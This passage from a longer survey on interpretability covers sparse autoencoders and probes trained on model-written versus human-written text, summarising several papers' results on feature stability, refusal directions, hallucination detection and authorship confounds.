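where p(w) is the model's probability for that token. This selects each token with exactly the right probability. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) runs the procedure in reverse, drawing random numbers that would have made the model produce a given text. The purpose is to find out what an altered model would have written with the same numbers. Many sets of numbers fit any one text, and nobody needs them to read the activations.

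A text's code can show that the text is untypical, in the same sense as for noise maps. If a person uses a word that the model gave a probability of 0.001, the number for that word has to be, on average, about 6.9 higher than a random draw. One such word is not unusual in a long text, but sampling would almost never use the code of a text full of them.

### One neuron with several apparent meanings

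Findings can fail to carry over even from one kind of human-written text to another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, an early language model that represents sentences but isn't designed to write them. The paper looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in each of four collections, one from the question site Quora, two from Wikipedia and one from novels.

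For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia collections began with a date and described historical events, and those from the novels described characters taking something out of a pocket or a bag. Anyone who used only one collection would have seen a clear pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion about what the neuron did.

Two people looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but for only 4 of 29 random sets. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Random directions in the activation space produced patterns as often as neurons did.

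Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The collections occupy different regions of the activation space, so their top sentences do too. Nearby sentences in that space tend to be alike, so the top ten often share something that has little to do with the neuron. People also see patterns that aren't there.

Some directions held in all four collections. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased for 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs tested. It did so in all four for 1.9% of pairs, a small share but far above chance. The recommendation to test every interpretation on several datasets applies equally to model-written text.

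### Training sparse autoencoders on a model's own text

Sparse autoencoders, already described for image generators, are also widely used on language models. Language-model researchers usually apply them to text the model did not write, whereas image researchers usually use the generator's own samples, which are convenient to obtain. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), for example, used activations recorded while the model processed the Pile, a large public collection of text.

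Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, argue that such text can mislead because it may fall outside the distribution of the model's training data, which developers often keep secret. Text from outside that distribution may produce activations that the model doesn't normally compute, and the autoencoder will use features to describe them. Because a trained model has learned the distribution of its training data, they consider its own samples the best available substitute for that data.

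They therefore gave each model only the special token that marks the beginning of a text and let it write from there, collecting about 100 million tokens for most models. They trained autoencoders on this text and on outside collections, twice each, with different random starting weights. If the features come from the model rather than from chance in the autoencoder's training, the two runs should find the same ones. The program pairs each feature of one autoencoder with one of the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and counts a pair as shared if the cosine between their directions is at least 0.7.

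In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features were shared between runs of a large autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, even though the runs differed only in their starting weights.

The first comparison used two Pythia models, which have had no training in following instructions, and collections of instructions that should be unfamiliar to them:

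| Shared features | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Own text | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Text written by the other Pythia model | 68.9% | 22.9% |
| Alpaca instructions | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct instructions | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN instructions | 61.1% | 12.8% |

The larger model's own text has a clear advantage, but two of the instruction collections do just as well as the smaller model's own text. The second row is the best evidence for the argument because each autoencoder was more stable on the text of the model it described, even though both models were trained on the same data and should produce similar text.

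The advantage disappeared against ordinary web text:

| Shared features | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

The model's own text ranked last for four of the five models and second for GPT-2. Each figure comes from one pair of runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance, but none of the results favour the method. Cho and colleagues suggest that these models already model web text well and that their own samples are not varied enough. Gemma's samples, for example, began with only 0.4% of the tokens in its vocabulary.

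Two further measures concern reconstruction. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces:

1 − E‖a − â‖² / E‖a − ā‖²

where a is an activation vector, â its reconstruction and ā the average vector. The cross-entropy difference measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when the program replaces its activations with the reconstructions. Tested on five collections, the autoencoders trained on a model's own text performed more consistently than those trained on FineWeb, which had much larger cross-entropy differences. They did about as well as those trained on the Pile. The choice between two human-written collections thus mattered more for reconstruction than whether the model or people had written the text.

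Cho and colleagues also trained classifiers on the reconstructed activations to judge the sentiment or grammar of sentences. Their method, which uses the model's own text, was the most accurate in 12 of 18 comparisons, but by very little. Accuracy over all 18 averaged 81.0% with the model's own text, 80.9% with FineWeb and 80.8% with the Pile. On one sentiment test with Gemma, their method was almost seven points less accurate than FineWeb.

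The last measure counts "fake features", which activate on more than 10% of random token sequences. The models' own text produced fewer of them in five of seven models. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the share was 0.42% (about 68 of 16,384 features), compared with 0.53% (88) for the Pile and 0.55% (90) for FineWeb. For GPT-2, the difference from the Pile was less than one feature. A feature that responds to random tokens may be hard to interpret but still represent the model accurately.

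### Own text or users' text

The results leave open whether a model's own distribution is the right standard. Much of the text a deployed model processes comes from users, including misspelt questions, pasted spreadsheets and text in languages the model seldom generates. If a spreadsheet produces unusual activations, the model still computes its answer from them, so a feature that describes them is accurate even if it never appears when the model generates text freely.

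A language model's own text can also leave things out, as a GAN's samples left out people and fences. Suppose a topic occurs in one in 1,000 web passages, but in only one in 100,000 passages that the model writes unprompted. In 100 million tokens, divided into passages of 512 tokens, the topic would appear in about 195 passages of web text and two of the model's own. An autoencoder trained on the model's text would be unlikely to learn a feature for the topic from two passages.

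The argument for using a model's own text is therefore strongest for questions about how the model writes, and weak for questions about how it handles a user's request. Text sampled from the beginning-of-text token is also not typical of a chat model's writing, which is nearly always a reply to someone. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test models trained to follow instructions.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, did study a chat model, the small Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained one autoencoder on the Pile and another on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and various chatbots, with 400 million tokens and identical settings for each. Each explained more of the variance on its own kind of text:

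| Explained variance | Tested on conversations | Tested on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on conversations | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Trained on the Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

The loss of six or seven points is an average, and some gaps are larger. Kissane and colleagues computed a "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and tested how many features they needed to rebuild it. One feature from the conversation autoencoder rebuilt it better than 32 from the Pile autoencoder. They suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for its autoencoder to learn a dedicated feature for them.

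The training text mattered more than the model. An autoencoder trained on base Qwen's activations from conversations reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations from the Pile.

These results support the objection to relying on a model's own text. An autoencoder trained only on the instructions, with no replies and a quarter as many tokens, also rebuilt the refusal direction better than the Pile autoencoder. This test favours instructions because the direction comes from them. The conversations contain replies from other chatbots, and the researchers didn't try replacing these with Qwen's own. They trained only one autoencoder per collection, so some of the difference between individual features could come from the starting weights, though a gap of 1 feature versus 32 is probably too large for that.

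More targeted training data may not solve the problem for abstract properties. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered and found that they transferred inconsistently to other datasets.

### Probes trained on one kind of text and tested on another

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Researchers often train probes on model-written text because they can request exactly the examples they need. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) started with 171 words for emotions. According to Anthropic's summary, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel each emotion, then derived a direction for each one from the activations on those stories. They then checked the directions on a large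 and varied collection of documents, as premise 2 requires.

Hallucination probes offer the most direct comparisons. These probes detect statements that are false or that a source document doesn't support. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained them on Llama 2 13B with two kinds of text. One was the model's own output. The other consisted of human-written reference texts, made unfaithful by editing either the text or the source it was supposed to follow. The scores are F1, which combines the share of hallucinations found with the share of alarms that are correct, so 1 is perfect:

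| Trained on → tested on | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written → model-written | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Human-written → model-written | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Model-written → human-written | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Human-written → human-written | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The scores in the second row are worse than they look, because random guessing at the best rate scores 0.43, 0.79 and 0.71 on the model-written texts. The probe trained on human-written restaurant descriptions had learned nothing useful about model-written ones. Probes trained on model-written text transferred well to human-written text for two tasks, but very poorly for news summaries.

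Authorship is only one possible reason for the collapse on news summaries, because the errors also differ. An editor who swaps a fact in a finished summary introduces a different kind of error from a model that misstates the article while summarizing it. CH-Wang and colleagues suspect that different labelling instructions contributed too.

Which model wrote the text seems to matter little when the errors are of the same kind. For each of five models, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a probe on the model's own answers and tested it on the other four models' answers. They measured AUC, the probability that an invented name or date gets a higher score than a correct one. It was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC on the model's own answers. Training the probes also slightly changed the network, so premise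 3 doesn't strictly hold. Results from probes that only read activations would be more informative about the original models.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had four models read 15,090 answers that six other models had written from source documents. Without altering the four models, they trained a linear probe on their activations to recognise unsupported answers. On new answers, the AUC was between 0.879 and 0.894. When they excluded one of the six writing models and the test documents from the training data, the AUC for that model's answers changed by between −0.018 and +0.013.

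Changing the dataset lowered scores much more. On another benchmark, the same probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries, which was 0.10 to 0.17 lower than for summaries from the original dataset. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test how well a model's activations reveal errors in its own answers, so their figures don't show how much harder errors are to detect when the model reading an answer didn't write it.

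*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that information represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. Representations of general information unrelated to the conversation mostly stayed the same. A direction that separates factual from non-factual sentences in isolation could therefore fail on the same sentences in a long conversation, whether a person or a model wrote them.

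### Authorship mistaken for falsehood

A probe can also learn to recognise who wrote a text instead of the property it is meant to detect. If every false example comes from a model and every true one from a person, a probe can score perfectly by recognising machine-written style. *Lost in Speech* (2026) demonstrates this with classifiers trained on such data, though they read text rather than another model's activations. The researchers had a language model rewrite 290 truthful Russian articles without changing the facts. One classifier, ReMBERT, flagged 35% of the originals as false and 100% of the rewritten versions.

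A second classifier, mDeBERTa, flagged 59% of the rewritten articles and 89% of the machine-written false ones, so it had learned something about truth as well as style. The original test could not show this difference between the two classifiers because it contained no truthful machine-written articles.

The same design would suit probes. It needs four groups of text, with true and false statements written by people and true and false statements written by the model, and the facts matched as closely as possible. If a probe's score rises when the model rewrites a true statement, the probe is responding partly to style. If the probe separates true from false equally well in human-written and model-written text, a finding from the model's text probably holds for similar text written by people.
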